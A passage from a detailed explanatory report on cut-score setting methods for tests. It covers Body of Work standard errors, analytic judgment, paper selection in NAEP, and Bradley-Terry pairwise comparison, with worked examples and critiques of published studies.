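The standard error of a cut score estimates how much the cut score would change if the exercise were repeated. Radwan and Rogers give two standard errors for the Massachusetts mathematics test. To get one of them, the analyst fits a curve for each panelist, takes the standard deviation of the resulting cut scores and divides it by the square root of the number of panelists. The result was about half a point, which implies that the 16 panelists' cut scores had a standard deviation of about 2 points.

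The other standard error comes from the pooled regression. Software reports a standard error for a and for b, written σa and σb, and the correlation ρ between the two estimates. The delta method then approximates how much small errors in a and b would change −a/b:

variance of the cut score ≈ σa²/b² + a²σb²/b⁴ − 2aρσaσb/b³

The standard error is the square root of this. (The formula printed in Radwan and Rogers omits the square on σb.) For the Massachusetts cut scores, the standard error was between 0.13 and 0.19 of a point, about a third of the figure based on the panelists' spread.

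In the invented example, the nine panelists' 36 votes give a delta-method standard error of 1.2 points. If the same panelists classified four samples at each score instead of one, and the votes split in the same proportions, there would be 144 votes and the standard error would fall to 0.6. But there would still be only nine panelists. If three of them happened to be strict, they would be strict about all 16 samples, and a new panel might have no strict members. The pooled formula leaves out these differences between panelists because it treats every vote as independent.

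Radwan and Rogers say it isn't clear which of the two figures to use, and that the choice may not matter because both tend to be under one point. The figure based on the spread among panelists is better for estimating what another panel would do. Even a standard error of half a point matters, because two standard errors either side of 42.7 gives a range of 41.7 to 43.7, so the lowest mark for Advanced could have been 42, 43 or 44.

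Even the larger figure is probably too small. Panelists discuss the samples between rounds, which brings their cut scores closer together without adding independent opinions. They also all classify the same tests, so neither standard error fully covers the chance that a different set of tests would have shifted all their cut scores. The low values describe only how precisely this panel and these tests set the cut scores, though Radwan and Rogers treat them as a sign that the cut scores are close to the true ones.

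The formula based on panelists' spread applies to a mean, but the 2011 NAEP panels used medians, so Bay and colleagues estimated the error in two other ways. One was the Maritz-Jarrett procedure, which uses the panelists' cut scores in rank order. The other was the bootstrap, in which they drew 1,000 new sets of panelists at random from the real panel, allowing repeats, and measured how much the median varied.

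For the twelfth-grade Advanced cut score, Maritz-Jarrett gave an error of 6.08 points and the bootstrap gave 1.06. Within each half of the panel, the two procedures nearly agreed, at 3.94 and 3.99 in one half and 0.88 and 0.89 in the other. It would be odd for the full panel to have a larger error than either half, so the 6.08 looks like a calculation mistake. Bay and colleagues had to compute the Maritz-Jarrett weights themselves because the published ones didn't cover panels of that size.

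### Where the calculation breaks down

The regression needs some disagreement between scores and classifications near the cut score. Suppose a panelist puts every sample with 38 points or fewer below Proficient and every sample with 42 or more at or above it. The calculation then fails, a problem called perfect separation. A steeper curve always fits the classifications better, so b has no finite best value, and any cut score between 38 and 42 fits equally well. The analyst can use the midpoint, 40, but that choice comes from convention rather than from the panelist's classifications.

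Separation is more likely when few samples are near the cut score, as with the portfolios of students with disabilities, or when panelists see the samples in score order and just look for a place to switch. The 2011 NAEP panels saw their samples in order from the highest score to the lowest, but didn't see the scores. Pooling usually avoids the problem because some other panelist will have switched at a different point. A panelist who puts nothing in Advanced is harder to handle, because that panelist has no individual cut score for Advanced. A similar problem arose in NAEP's 1998 software with a different rating method, in which some ratings implied an infinitely high or low cut score. The software substituted an arbitrary limit, and Chen and colleagues say that staff then needed to talk to the panelist.

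A less visible problem is that errors in the samples' scores make the regression slope shallower, because the regression treats every score as exact. NAEP doesn't normally give individual students scores, so Bay and colleagues had to estimate one for each student from two essay marks and the overall distribution of ability. An estimate from so little work can easily be too high or too low.

The choice of samples can also move the cut score. Suppose a set of samples has an average score of 30, and 80 percent of the variation in scores reflects real differences in quality. A score of 42.5 probably includes some luck, and the expected quality of a sample with that score is 30 + 0.8 × 12.5, or 40. Panelists who respond only to quality and draw the line at 40 will therefore split evenly over samples that score 42.5, and the regression will put the cut score there. If the organizers had chosen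 samples with an average score of 40, the same panelists would have produced a cut score of 40.

The most serious difficulty arises when panelists value something that the total score doesn't record. Loomis and colleagues thought NAEP panelists were probably judging in a noncompensatory way, so that a strong essay couldn't make up for a weak one, although it could in the scoring. During the planning of the 1998 trial, one argument for showing panelists the scores was that it would stop them from judging this way. Showing the scores would probably have made the classifications follow them more closely, but it wouldn't have settled whether a student with one good essay and one bad one is proficient.

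A panelist might put a pair of essays in Proficient only if both have marks of at least 4 out of 6. If the organizers choose only pairs whose marks differ by no more than one point, the highest failing total is 7 (a 4 and a 3) and the lowest passing total is 8 (two 4s), so the cut score lies between them. If they choose only pairs whose marks differ by at least two points, the highest failing total is 9 (a 6 and a 3) and the lowest passing total is 10 (a 6 and a 4), so the cut score lies between those instead. The panelist applied the same rule both times, but the choice of samples moved the cut score by 2 points on a scale from 2 to 12. Massachusetts avoided this by leaving out uneven tests. Bay and colleagues list no such rule for the 2011 writing samples, so some of the apparent inconsistency in those classifications may have come from panelists who judged uneven work consistently, by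 a standard that can't be stated as a total score.

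## Analytic judgment: classifying one task at a time

In analytic judgment, panelists classify every student's answers to one task before moving on to the next, and an analyst adds up the cut scores for the tasks. So a panelist who thinks a student needs two good essays to be Proficient can't apply that rule. Plake and Hambleton developed several variants of the method in the late 1990s. *Setting Cut-Scores for Complex Performance Assessments* (Abbott, 2006) describes and criticizes the one they tried on Pennsylvania's grade 8 mathematics test.

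### Twelve categories and a boundary mean

The Pennsylvania levels were Novice, Apprentice, Proficient and Advanced. They ranged from a minimal grasp of rudimentary concepts at Novice to a broad and deep understanding of complex ones at Advanced. Each level was divided into low, medium and high, for twelve categories in all. A panelist could therefore rate an answer as barely Proficient without imagining a borderline student.

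Panelists start with anonymous answers to the first task, which cover the whole range of marks, but they don't see the marks. Each panelist places every answer in one of the twelve categories. The group then discusses the answers they classified differently, and each panelist independently makes any changes. They do the same for the next task, with the students' papers in a different order.

The cut score for a task is the mean mark of the answers placed in the two categories that touch the boundary. Suppose a task is marked from 1 to 4, and these invented marks belong to the answers on either side of the boundary between Apprentice and Proficient:

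| Category | Marks of the answers placed there |
|---|---|
| High Apprentice | 2, 2, 3 |
| Low Proficient | 2, 3, 3 |

The six marks add up to 15, so the cut score is 2.5. If two panelists place the same answer at the boundary, its mark counts twice. If a second task has a cut score of 2.8, the cut score for both together is 5.3, and a student needs 6 of the 8 points to be Proficient.

The result depends on which answers the organizers supply, as it did with the average-borderline calculation in NAEP's 1998 trial. Two more answers with a mark of 3 in low Proficient would have raised this cut score to 2.63.

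Multiple-choice questions leave no work to classify, so the Pennsylvania panelists used a version of the yes-or-no Angoff procedure. For each question, they predicted whether a typical student in each category would answer correctly. The number of yeses for a category was its typical student's expected score, and the analyst averaged the expected scores for the two categories on either side of each boundary.

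### The Pennsylvania study

The 14 panelists in Plake and Hambleton's study were 11 mathematics teachers and three school administrators. They worked in four groups of three or four, and each group had 50 student papers. They judged 75 multiple-choice questions and four open ones. Two of the open questions were the same for every group, and the other two varied by group.

On the first common question, marked from 1 to 4, the groups arrived at these cut scores. The number of placements behind each one is in parentheses:

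| Cut score | Group A | Group B | Group C | Group D | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apprentice | 1.27 (22) | 1.28 (46) | 1.27 (55) | 1.30 (10) | 1.28 |
| Proficient | 2.27 (37) | 2.53 (32) | 2.68 (28) | 2.30 (20) | 2.44 |
| Advanced | 3.13 (16) | 3.69 (18) | 3.91 (24) | 3.29 (21) | 3.54 |

The weighted means for the second common question were 1.54 for Apprentice, 2.52 for Proficient and 3.56 for Advanced. The multiple-choice questions contributed 24.21, 46.11 and 65.57 points. Adding the remaining two open questions gave final cut scores of 30.03, 54.91 and 78.03, out of 91 if every open question had a top mark of 4. Weighting each open question by its placements reproduces the Apprentice total exactly but gives about 55.1 for Proficient and 78.3 for Advanced, so the published totals may contain small errors.

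More than four-fifths of each final cut score came from predictions about multiple-choice questions. The study is therefore a weak test of classifying students' work, which is what distinguishes the method from Angoff.

Abbott quotes Plake and Hambleton as finding "a high level of agreement in the ratings", but points out that the groups' cut scores differed substantially. On the first common question, group A's and group C's Advanced cut scores were 0.78 apart, about a fifth of a 4-point scale. On the second, they were 0.76 apart. If those two questions were the whole test, the Advanced cut score would be 6.32 for group A and 7.86 for group C. A student with a 4 and a 3 would be Advanced under group A's cut score, but would need two 4s under group C's.

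Group A's Apprentice and Proficient cut scores are the same for both common questions, and so are its three placement counts. That would be an unlikely coincidence and may be a copying mistake. But the groups disagree even without group A, because groups C and D were more than half a point apart on each question.

The groups disagreed more about the multiple-choice questions, at least at the lower levels. Their Apprentice cut scores on those questions ranged from 19.50 to 28.13. If we add up the cut scores for the parts that every group judged, group A's Apprentice total is 22.0 and group B's is 31.0. The Advanced totals are closer together, between 70.7 and 74.4, partly because some differences cancelled out. Group A had the lowest Advanced cut score on both common open questions but the highest on the multiple-choice questions.

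The panelists were content, giving average ratings of 3.2 for overall satisfaction and 3.4 for confidence in the cut scores on a scale from 1 to 4. But each panelist had worked in only one group, so their confidence is little evidence that another group would have agreed with them.

### When few answers fall at a boundary

Group D's cut scores on one of its unique questions were 2.00 for Apprentice and 1.72 for Proficient, so a student could apparently reach the higher level with a lower mark. The Apprentice cut score came from only three placements. Group D had three panelists, so all three placements could have been of a single student's answer.

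One placement can change a mean of so few marks considerably. One more placement, of an answer marked 4, would have raised group D's Apprentice cut score from 2.00 to 2.50. Group C had 86 placements at the Proficient boundary on one of its unique questions, with a mean of 3.19, so an extra 4 there would have raised the cut score by less than 0.01.

Averaging over the groups put the cut scores back in order, so the problem isn't visible in the final totals. On another unique question, every group's Apprentice cut score was 1.00, the lowest mark. All the answers at that boundary had that same mark, so the marking couldn't separate Novice from Apprentice work, even if the panelists saw a difference.

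Part of the difficulty is that boundary means use only some of the judgments. If every panelist classified all 50 papers, the panel made 700 classifications of answers to the first common question, of which 329 counted toward a cut score. A logistic regression would have used all 700. Organizers don't know where panelists will see each boundary until a first round is over, but they could then add answers near it for a second round, much as Body of Work organizers do for pinpointing.

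### Judging spoken clinical English

Health professionals who trained in another language must show that their English is good enough to practice in Australia. Many take the Occupational English Test, in which they act out a consultation with a patient. Language teachers trained as raters mark the recordings. In *How much is enough?*, Pill and McNamara (2016) used analytic judgment to find the marks that doctors, nurses and physiotherapists would consider good enough.

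The panels had 13 members for medicine, 18 for nursing and eight for physiotherapy, and each member judged 24 to 26 recordings. They used a shorter scale with seven categories: unsatisfactory, not yet competent, competent and strong, with one more between each neighboring pair. Plake and Hambleton had suggested this version too, and Pill and McNamara cite later work in which the shorter scale made little difference to the cut scores. Panelists had to imagine that they were supervising the recorded person in entry-level clinical practice. After discussing four to six recordings in a workshop, they judged another 20 at home, in varying orders and without knowing the raters' scores.

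Each recording was a single role-play, and panelists gave it one classification, so there were no task cut scores to add. The study therefore tests the categories and the boundary means, but not how well analytic judgment combines tasks.

The medicine panel's cut scores were 4.05, 4.34 and 4.73, on a scale from 1.00 to 5.33. The middle one, which separates passing from failing, came from 84 placements. The lowest came from 18 and the highest from 42. The physiotherapy panel put too few recordings near the lowest boundary to set a cut score there.

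These three cut scores are close together, perhaps partly because of the method. Doctors often disagreed about a recording, and their placements of one recording covered five of the seven categories. Five recordings were placed in all three boundary categories, so their scores counted toward all three means. If the placements had been unrelated to the raters' scores, each boundary mean would have been close to the average score of all the recordings, about 4.40. Disagreement between panelists and raters therefore pulls the cut scores toward that average. A logistic regression would show this disagreement as a shallow slope, but the boundary means still look usable.

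This could help explain the results when Pill and McNamara applied the new cut scores to 30 candidates in each profession. In nursing, the number in the top grade rose from 2 to 10, the number in the bottom grade rose from 5 to 10, and the number who passed fell from 15 to 13. In medicine, the number in the top grade rose from 3 to 8, while passes fell from 20 to 16. In physiotherapy, passes stayed at 23. Pill and McNamara interpret these results as greater recognition of strong communicators and a somewhat tougher minimum standard. But the scoring criteria changed at the same time as the cut scores, and they acknowledge they can't separate the two effects.

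The panelists and the raters mostly ranked the candidates alike. Pill and McNamara counted a clear difference when the panelists' ranking put a recording among others at least two grades away from its own. They found this for 4 of the 26 medicine recordings, 6 of the 25 in nursing and 3 of the 24 in physiotherapy. This is reasonable support for letting language teachers apply a standard that clinicians set, although similar rankings don't prove that the two groups were listening for the same things.

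The panelists were also told to ignore clinical knowledge and judge only communication. Pill and McNamara couldn't tell how far the panelists managed this. Davidson (2018), in *How Valid are Domain Experts' Judgments of Workplace Communication?*, studied 18 doctors who judged referral letters from the same test's writing section. Clinical competence influenced a minority of their decisions. Experts can evidently judge one component in isolation most of the time, but their views on the other components sometimes affect their decisions.

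The doctors in Davidson's study also set a slightly stricter pass mark than the existing one, in line with the other studies of this test. There is little else to compare these results with. Elder, McNamara and colleagues remark in *Developing and validating language proficiency standards for non-native English speaking health professionals* that published reports have neglected procedures of this kind, especially for performances such as role-plays.

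### What adding up gains and loses

Judging one task at a time gives panelists less to hold in mind. They can compare 50 answers to the same question, and a weak or brilliant answer elsewhere in a student's paper is less likely to affect how they judge this one. These advantages matter more as the work gets longer, whether it's a portfolio or an AI agent's output. Separate cut scores for each task also show where panelists disagree, as the Pennsylvania groups did over the multiple-choice questions.

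Analytic judgment also lets organizers keep students with uneven marks, whom Massachusetts left out when it used Body of Work. The panel can use both the strong and the weak answers of such a student, since nobody has to reconcile them.

A drawback of analytic judgment is that nobody decides which combinations of marks are good enough. Suppose two tasks each have a Proficient cut score of 2.5 out of 4, for a total of 5. A student with marks of 4 and 1 is Proficient, and so is a student with a 3 and a 2. The first student's weaker answer has the lowest possible mark, and panelists reading both answers together might well have refused to call that student Proficient. A program could instead require a minimum mark on every task, but panelists who have only seen separate answers haven't judged whether it should.

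Adding the cut scores for separate tasks can also change how hard a level is to reach, which a program may accept but its panelists didn't choose. Suppose four tasks have normally distributed marks with the same spread, any two of them correlate at 0.5, and the Advanced cut score on each is one standard deviation above the average. About 16 percent of students reach Advanced on any one task. The sum of the four cut scores is four single-task standard deviations above the average total, but the standard deviation of the total is only 3.16 times that of a single task. The overall cut score is therefore 1.26 standard deviations of the total above the average, and only about 10 percent of students reach it. The effect reverses for the lowest level. If 84 percent of students reach the lowest cut score on each task, about 90 percent reach it overall.

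Hambleton lists methods, such as the dominant profile method, in which panelists judge sets of scores instead of the work itself. One possible fix is for a panel to set the task cut scores first and then decide separately which combinations qualify, such as whether scores of 4 and 1 should count as Proficient. This would make the rule explicit, though panelists might decide differently with the answers in front of them.

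### Abbott's critique and what would answer it

Abbott rates the Pennsylvania procedure from 1 to 3 on ten criteria that Berk published in 1986. It gets full marks on five, including ease of calculation and explanation. It gets the lowest mark on two, because Plake and Hambleton didn't account for measurement error or estimate how often students would be placed in the wrong level. Abbott also gives full marks for statistical soundness, arguing that means are appropriate and easy to understand. That rating seems generous because one group's Apprentice cut score was higher than its Proficient cut score.

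The multiple-choice part draws the most criticism. A yes-or-no answer treats a student's chance of success on a question as either 0 or 100 percent, but most students know part of what a question requires. Abbott cites research by Reckase and Bay in which the yes-or-no procedure set the lowest cut scores lower than panelists intended and the highest ones higher. This is a serious problem for the Pennsylvania totals but not for classifying open answers, so a test made up only of open tasks would avoid it.

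The evidence also has gaps. Plake and Hambleton didn't say how they chose the panelists, and they left out 30 multiple-choice questions, so nobody could compare the results with the state's own cut scores. They didn't report standard errors, how consistent each panelist was, or how closely panelists agreed. The 1999 testing standards that Cizek and colleagues reproduce call for much of this, including the level of agreement among judges, the measurement error near each cut score, and the share of examinees who would get the same classification a second time.

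We can roughly estimate a standard error from the published figures by treating the four groups as independent panels and using only the parts they all judged. The standard error of their average is about 2.2 points for the Apprentice cut score and 0.8 for the Advanced one. Nearly all of the 2.2 comes from the multiple-choice predictions. The estimated standard error for the Massachusetts panel was about half a point on a 50-point test.

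Abbott's objection to discussion is less convincing. Abbott worries that discussing the work and seeing how students normally perform will lead panelists to accept current performance. But Abbott also counts it as a strength that real work keeps panelists from setting unrealistically high or low cut scores. Both points describe the same influence, and whether it is a weakness or a strength depends on whether the program wants to raise standards or describe them.

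Abbott calls for replication and for a test of whether panels of 20 or more would agree closely. A larger panel would reduce the effect of a few strict or lenient members, but it would still produce only one set of cut scores. Hambleton prefers two separate full-size panels, which would show more directly whether the cut scores repeat. Hambleton puts a typical state panel at 15 to 20 people and accepts smaller independent subpanels as a cheaper check. The four Pennsylvania groups were close to such subpanels, but had three or four people each.

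For a fair comparison, both panels would need to classify the same answers to every open question, with enough answers near each boundary to give stable means. They could then read some complete papers with totals close to the cut score, half with even marks and half with uneven ones. If the panels put most of the even papers in Proficient but not the uneven ones, the total would leave out a distinction that they care about.

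## Selecting borderline papers and comparing papers in pairs

Analytic judgment estimates the mark of borderline work from the marks of answers that panelists sort next to a boundary. In paper selection, panelists pick out the borderline work directly. They read a packet of marked student papers on one task and choose those that are just good enough for a level. The average mark of those papers is the cut score for the task. If four panelists pick papers marked 3, 4, 4 and 4 for Proficient, the cut score is 3.75. The analyst then combines the cut scores for the separate tasks, so here too nobody decides which combinations of strong and weak work are good enough.

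Hambleton uses the name more loosely, for a method in which panelists sort work into categories. That sounds closer to analytic judgment.

### The 1992 writing panels

NAEP's governing board decided in 1990 to report results by level, and its first attempt, in mathematics, went badly. *NAEP Weighing 1st Standards for Reading, Writing* (Rothman, 1992) reports that technical experts, including some reviewers the board had hired, questioned the validity and reliability of the results. For the 1992 tests, the board hired American College Testing to run the panels.

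In July 1992, 66 writing panelists met in St. Louis to set levels for grades 4, 8 and 12. They included teachers, other educators and people from outside education. The meeting lasted five days according to American College Testing's *Description of Writing Achievement Levels-Setting Process and Proposed Achievement Level Definitions*, or four according to Rothman. Panelists first took the writing test. They then turned the board's general definitions into working descriptions and identified sample papers. After training, they completed the paper selection process, then reviewed the descriptions and chose papers to illustrate each level.

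The draft descriptions for fourth grade depended heavily on how much detail a student supplied. Basic writing had a central idea and some supporting details, Proficient writing had enough detail to get its purpose across to the intended reader, and Advanced writing elaborated further. The descriptions didn't specify how much detail was just enough to reach a level, so the panelists had to decide this by choosing papers.

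It isn't clear whether they knew the papers' marks. The National Academies' *Setting Achievement Levels* (2017) describes a similar procedure in the 1992 mathematics and reading panels. For each long question, a mathematics panelist read 20 to 25 students' responses and a reading panelist read 24, and each picked three, one for the borderline of each level. These panelists could probably have guessed the marks even if they weren't told, because they had scored their own answers with the official guides and, after the first round, saw what share of students had earned each mark.

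As in Body of Work, hiding the marks makes panelists' choices better evidence about the work. But in paper selection, it also lets any disagreement between a panelist and a scorer about a paper affect the cut score.

American College Testing found the results "logical and consistent" across levels and grades, and the panelists rated the experience very positively. This is weak support, because cut scores that rose steadily from Basic to Advanced would look logical even if all of them were too high.

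Rothman also reports a study in which two separate sets of panelists came to essentially the same judgments, but doesn't specify which subject they were judging. Mel Webb, who directed the project, said that no standard existed for judging reliability in this kind of work, so some people would call the result very reliable and others somewhat unreliable. He also expected the validity studies then under way to show only a degree of validity, which other professionals would have to accept or reject.

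The company later cited panelists' favorable evaluations as evidence that the mathematics and reading exercises had worked. The National Academies point out that between 35 and 44 percent of those panelists were not definitely willing to sign a statement recommending the levels. Most of these said they probably would sign, which suggests reservations more than rejection. These responses are also weak evidence about how well picking papers worked, because the panelists spent much of their time on Angoff estimates for shorter questions.

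The writing levels that NAEP went on to use came from a later exercise. According to NCES's *Interpret results*, the board established them in 1998, and NCES still considered them to be on a trial basis. Loomis and Hanick (2000), in *Developing Achievement Levels for the 1998 NAEP in Writing*, report that 88 panelists rated the writing tasks one by one. Instead of picking papers, each panelist estimated the average mark that borderline students would earn on a task. The writing test had a new framework by then, so the change of method doesn't necessarily reflect a judgment on paper selection. But estimates do have a practical advantage, because a panelist can give an average such as 3.6, which no single paper has as its mark.

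### How the packet and the marks affect the cut score

Suppose ten panelists are setting the Proficient cut score for an essay marked from 1 to 6. They all agree that just-Proficient work is better than a typical 3 and a little worse than a typical 4. The packet contains one strong paper marked 3 and one weak paper marked 4, and both seem about right. Five panelists pick each, so the cut score is 3.5. If the organizers had included a typical 3 instead of the strong one, all ten panelists would have picked the weak 4, and the cut score would have been 4.0. If this happened on both essays of a two-essay test, the total cut score would rise by a full point.

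Whole-number marks also hide differences between panels. A stricter panel that passed over the weak 4 and picked a typical 4 would still get a cut score of 4.0, but a slightly stricter panel than that, which picked a weak 5, would get 5.0. The long questions in the 1992 mathematics and reading tests had marks from 1 to 4, so a panelist who wanted a different mark for each of the three levels had only four sets of marks to choose from.

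Using only whole marks may push the highest and lowest cut scores apart. Loomis and Hanick describe a field trial of Item Score String Estimation, in which panelists gave the mark they expected a borderline student to earn on each task. Like the yes-or-no procedure for multiple-choice questions, this method set the Advanced cut score too high and the Basic one too low. Rounding would have this effect, because if just-Advanced students average 5.6 on a task and just-Basic students average 1.4, the nearest whole marks are 6 and 1. Paper selection could have the same problem if panelists look for the paper a borderline student would most likely write.

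Averaging the picks can have the opposite effect, as it can with the boundary means in analytic judgment. Suppose the packet's average mark is 3.5, and one pick in five bears no relation to the mark, because the panelist sees the paper very differently from the scorer. Those stray picks will average 3.5 whichever level the panelist has in mind. Each cut score is then 0.8 times the intended one, plus 0.2 × 3.5:

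| Level | Intended cut score | Cut score after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Proficient | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Advanced | 5.5 | 5.1 |

Basic has become harder to reach and Advanced easier, while Proficient has hardly changed. Using the median would limit the effect of stray picks. However, the median of whole-number marks is nearly always a whole number or a half, so the cut score would be coarse again.

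*A Standard Setting Exercise*, an analysis of experts' pass-fail judgments of written papers, reports a disagreement of this kind. Most experts would be expected to pass papers rated 6 or more, but they considered one paper rated 6 a more certain pass than another rated 11. The analysis treats this as a reason to doubt the original ratings. It could also mean that the experts valued something the raters weren't asked to reward. Either way, a paper selection panel would have contributed a 6 to the average if it picked the first paper and an 11 if it picked the second.

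### Comparing two papers at a time

The coarseness and the doubtful ratings both come from the marks, so another way of putting papers on a scale would help. In pairwise comparison, judges see two samples and say which is better. They don't need a scoring guide and don't have to agree on how good either sample is. A strict judge and a lenient judge can both prefer the same essay, even if one would have given it a 3 and the other a 5.

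The psychologist Louis Thurstone showed in 1927 how to turn such choices into a scale. Most current work uses a later version called the Bradley-Terry model. Each sample has a value, and the chance that a judge prefers sample A to sample B depends only on the difference between their values, a and b:

P(A beats B) = exp(a − b) / (1 + exp(a − b))

If a is 2.1 and b is 1.0, the difference is 1.1 and exp(1.1) is about 3, so the probability that a judge prefers A is about 3/(1 + 3), or 3/4. The probability follows the same S-shaped curve as in the Body of Work regression, with a second sample in place of the cut score.

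The model can also predict the result for two samples that nobody has compared. If B would beat a third sample, C, three times out of four, then C's value is 1.1 below B's and 2.2 below A's, so A should beat C nine times out of ten. Judges therefore need to compare only a fraction of the possible pairs. Software finds the values that make all the observed choices most probable, provided that chains of comparisons link the samples.

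A sample that wins every comparison has no finite best-fitting value, so the software has to assign one by convention. The same problem arises with perfect separation in the Body of Work regression. The model also assumes that quality can be measured on a single scale. If judges prefer A to B for its ideas, B to C for its organization and C to A for its grammar, no set of values will fit their choices well. Analysts therefore check how far the choices involving each sample, and those made by each judge, depart from the model's predictions.

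Pairwise comparison is most useful when there is no total score or nobody trusts it. A Body of Work analysis needs a score for every sample before it can find the cut score, and the Bradley-Terry values can serve as those scores. This could suit portfolios, and perhaps the outputs of AI agents, which often have no score scale. Experts already compare AI-made deliverables in pairs for GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI.

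### Placing standards on a scale of student writing

A 2023 Australian study tested a method called Scaled Exemplar Standard Setting, which combines the two approaches. Teachers first compared students' stories in pairs to build a scale. They then picked points on that scale to represent the grades A to E. The second stage closely resembles paper selection, except that each paper has a finely graded value instead of a whole-number mark.

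The researchers collected 625 stories from schools in Queensland and Western Australia and chose 279 for new comparisons. The selection covered the full range of school grades and a variety of schools. The judges, 31 teachers from Queensland and 22 from Western Australia, worked online and chose the story in each pair that showed more advanced writing skills. Each judge made between 41 and 121 comparisons, for a total of 3,009. The researchers added 3,532 earlier comparisons of Western Australian stories, which brought the total to 6,541 comparisons of 324 stories, or about 40 per story.

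They dropped one judge, whose choices fitted the model very poorly. The other judges' choices mostly followed a consistent order, although 29 of the 324 stories fitted less well than the rest. Another 40 stories had extreme values, presumably because they had won or lost every comparison.

For each of Years 4, 6 and 8, the researchers then chose eight stories at roughly equal distances along the scale, avoiding any that judges had ranked inconsistently. Subject experts read these stories to confirm that each was visibly better than the one below it, and suggested replacements where they disagreed about the order. These choices made the second stage easier, but they also removed the work that people find hardest to place, as did the Massachusetts rules against uneven tests.

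In the second stage, 28 teachers saw the eight stories in order, next to short descriptions of the five grades. Working alone, they chose the point on the scale that best represented each grade, starting with A. They could choose a point between two stories. Here are the median choices, with the standard deviation among judges in parentheses:

| Grade | Year 4 (11 judges) | Year 6 (9 judges) | Year 8 (10 judges) |
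|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.8 (0.7) | 6.9 (0.8) | 8.0 (0.5) |
| B | 4.4 (1.1) | 4.7 (0.6) | 4.8 (1.0) |
| C | 0.1 (1.8) | 1.7 (1.3) | 2.8 (1.2) |
| D | −2.7 (1.3) | −1.3 (2.1) | 0.0 (1.2) |
| E | −4.5 (0.9) | −3.9 (1.9) | −2.0 (1.2) |

The judges agreed fairly well about A but much less about some of the lower grades. For a C in Year 4, the standard deviation was 1.8. If two stories are that far apart, judges should prefer the better one about 86 percent of the time, so teachers can easily see the difference.

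Some judges were also stricter than others across all five grades. On the study's point scale, neighboring stories were 20 points apart. In Year 4, the strictest judge's average choice was 50 points, or two and a half stories, above the most lenient judge's. The gap was 37 points in Year 6 and 28 in Year 8. Comparing stories in pairs had kept differences in strictness out of the scale, but those differences returned when teachers had to decide what work at each grade looks like.

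The gap in Year 6 would have been larger if the researchers hadn't removed a judge whose average was 68 points below the others'. Removing a judge from the first stage for inconsistent choices is fairly easy to defend. It is harder to defend removing one from the second stage for a very low average, because the judge may have misunderstood the task or may just have a very low standard. The researchers could have reported the results with and without that judge.

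They point out that the medians run in the right order from A to E, but this is a weak test because the judges saw the stories already in order and had been asked to place the grades from the top down. They also say that the spread for a grade is typically much smaller than the difference between year levels. That isn't true of a B, whose median rose by less than 0.1 from Year 6 to Year 8, while the standard deviations were 0.6 and 1.0.

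The results also show where the typical story for each grade falls, not where the grade begins, because judges chose the story that best represented each grade. In Year 4, the typical B is at 4.4 and the typical C is at 0.1, but no judge said where between them a C becomes a B. The midpoint, about 2.2, is a reasonable guess if the two grades are equally wide. To get a cut score from the panel itself, the researchers would have had to ask judges for the weakest acceptable B, as is done in paper selection.

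Building the scale required 3,009 new comparisons, which would have taken about 250 hours at five minutes each. If the judges were comparing portfolios that each took half an hour to read, the same number of comparisons would take about 3,000 hours, unless judges remembered portfolios they had already read.

### What the reliability figure measures

Studies of pairwise comparison usually report a separation index, which runs from 0 to 1 and estimates the share of variation in the samples' values that reflects real differences rather than error. The Australian study's index was 0.951 with all the judges and 0.962 without the one whose choices fitted poorly. Both values are high, but the index depends a lot on which samples are in the set.

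The 324 stories included work by children from pre-primary to Year 8. Their values had a standard deviation of 4.6, and when two stories are that far apart, judges should prefer the better one about 99 percent of the time. With that much variation, an index of 0.962 implies a typical error of about 0.9 in each story's value. If another set of stories had the same error but a true standard deviation of only 1.5, as might happen within a single grade, the index would be 1.5² / (1.5² + 0.9²), or about 0.74. It would be lower because the stories were closer in value, even though the judges were just as careful and the estimates just as precise.

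For setting a cut score, precision near the cut matters more than the index for the whole set. An agency could raise the index by adding very weak and very strong samples, but this would not make the results more precise for students close to the boundary.

How a program chooses pairs can also inflate the index. Some programs use the results of earlier comparisons to choose later pairs, so that judges spend their time on samples of similar quality. Suppose two essays are equally good, but one wins its first few comparisons by luck. The program then pairs that essay mostly with other winners and the second essay mostly with losers. The two may never be compared directly, and the accidental gap between them can remain in the final results and count as a real difference in quality.

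A more direct check is to divide the judges into two groups at random, have each group compare the same samples, and see how closely the two scales agree. But close agreement would only show that the judges prefer the same things. If they all favored longer stories, both groups would produce much the same order, regardless of the criteria in the grade descriptions.

### Why a ranking doesn't set a standard

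The Bradley-Terry model uses only the differences between samples' values, so adding 5 to every value changes none of its predictions. The comparisons alone therefore don't determine the value at which work becomes good enough. If every student's writing improved by the same amount next year, judges comparing the new essays with each other would produce the same scale as before. To detect the improvement, they would need to compare some of the new essays with old ones that already had values.

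Setting a cut score requires a standard as well as a ranking, as the 1998 writing levels show. The National Assessment Governing Board's *National Assessment of Educational Progress Achievement Levels* (2001) gives the fourth-grade cut scores as 115 for Basic, 176 for Proficient and 225 for Advanced, on a scale with an average of 150 and a standard deviation of 35. Proficient therefore begins about three-quarters of a standard deviation above the average. The board could not have chosen 176 over 150 or 200 from a ranking of fourth graders' essays alone, even a perfect one.

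The right place for the cut score also depends on what the standard is for. Cizek and colleagues cite four purposes that Robert Linn distinguished in 1994: urging schools to do better, giving concrete examples of what students should be able to do, holding educators accountable, and certifying students' achievement. Organizers who want to raise expectations might open the meeting by telling panelists how low earlier standards were, and the panel may then set a higher cut score. A panel deciding who can graduate might set a lower one on the same ranking.

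A testing program could use pairwise comparison to build the scale and a Body of Work panel to set the standard. One group of judges would compare samples in pairs. A separate panel, without seeing the resulting order, would classify samples from across the scale against the level descriptions. Logistic regression would then find the cut score as usual, with Bradley-Terry values in place of total scores. The Australian study separated the two kinds of judgment into stages, but 25 of the 28 teachers who placed the grades had also compared the stories. Using two different groups would give a fairer test of whether one group's order agrees with the levels another group assigns.

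## How repeatable the cut scores are

If a testing program repeats a Body of Work exercise with new panelists, they will probably place some essays in different levels. The cut score may hardly change, because strict and lenient decisions cancel out. It may also change a lot, even if the members of each panel agree closely. Switching to another method may change the cut score too, even if the panelists have the same idea of what Proficient means. A program therefore needs separate evidence of agreement about a sample, agreement between panels and agreement between methods.

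The 2011 national writing study is useful for the first two because it included a small replication. Its organizers divided the 55 panelists into a grade 8 panel of 27 and a grade 12 panel of 28, then split each panel into two groups of 13 or 14. Bay and colleagues matched the groups as closely as they could on occupation, gender, region and race. Each panelist classified 50 pairs of essays in each round. The two groups in a grade shared 22 of these pairs, and the other 28 came from different writing tasks of about equal difficulty.

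### Agreement about a sample

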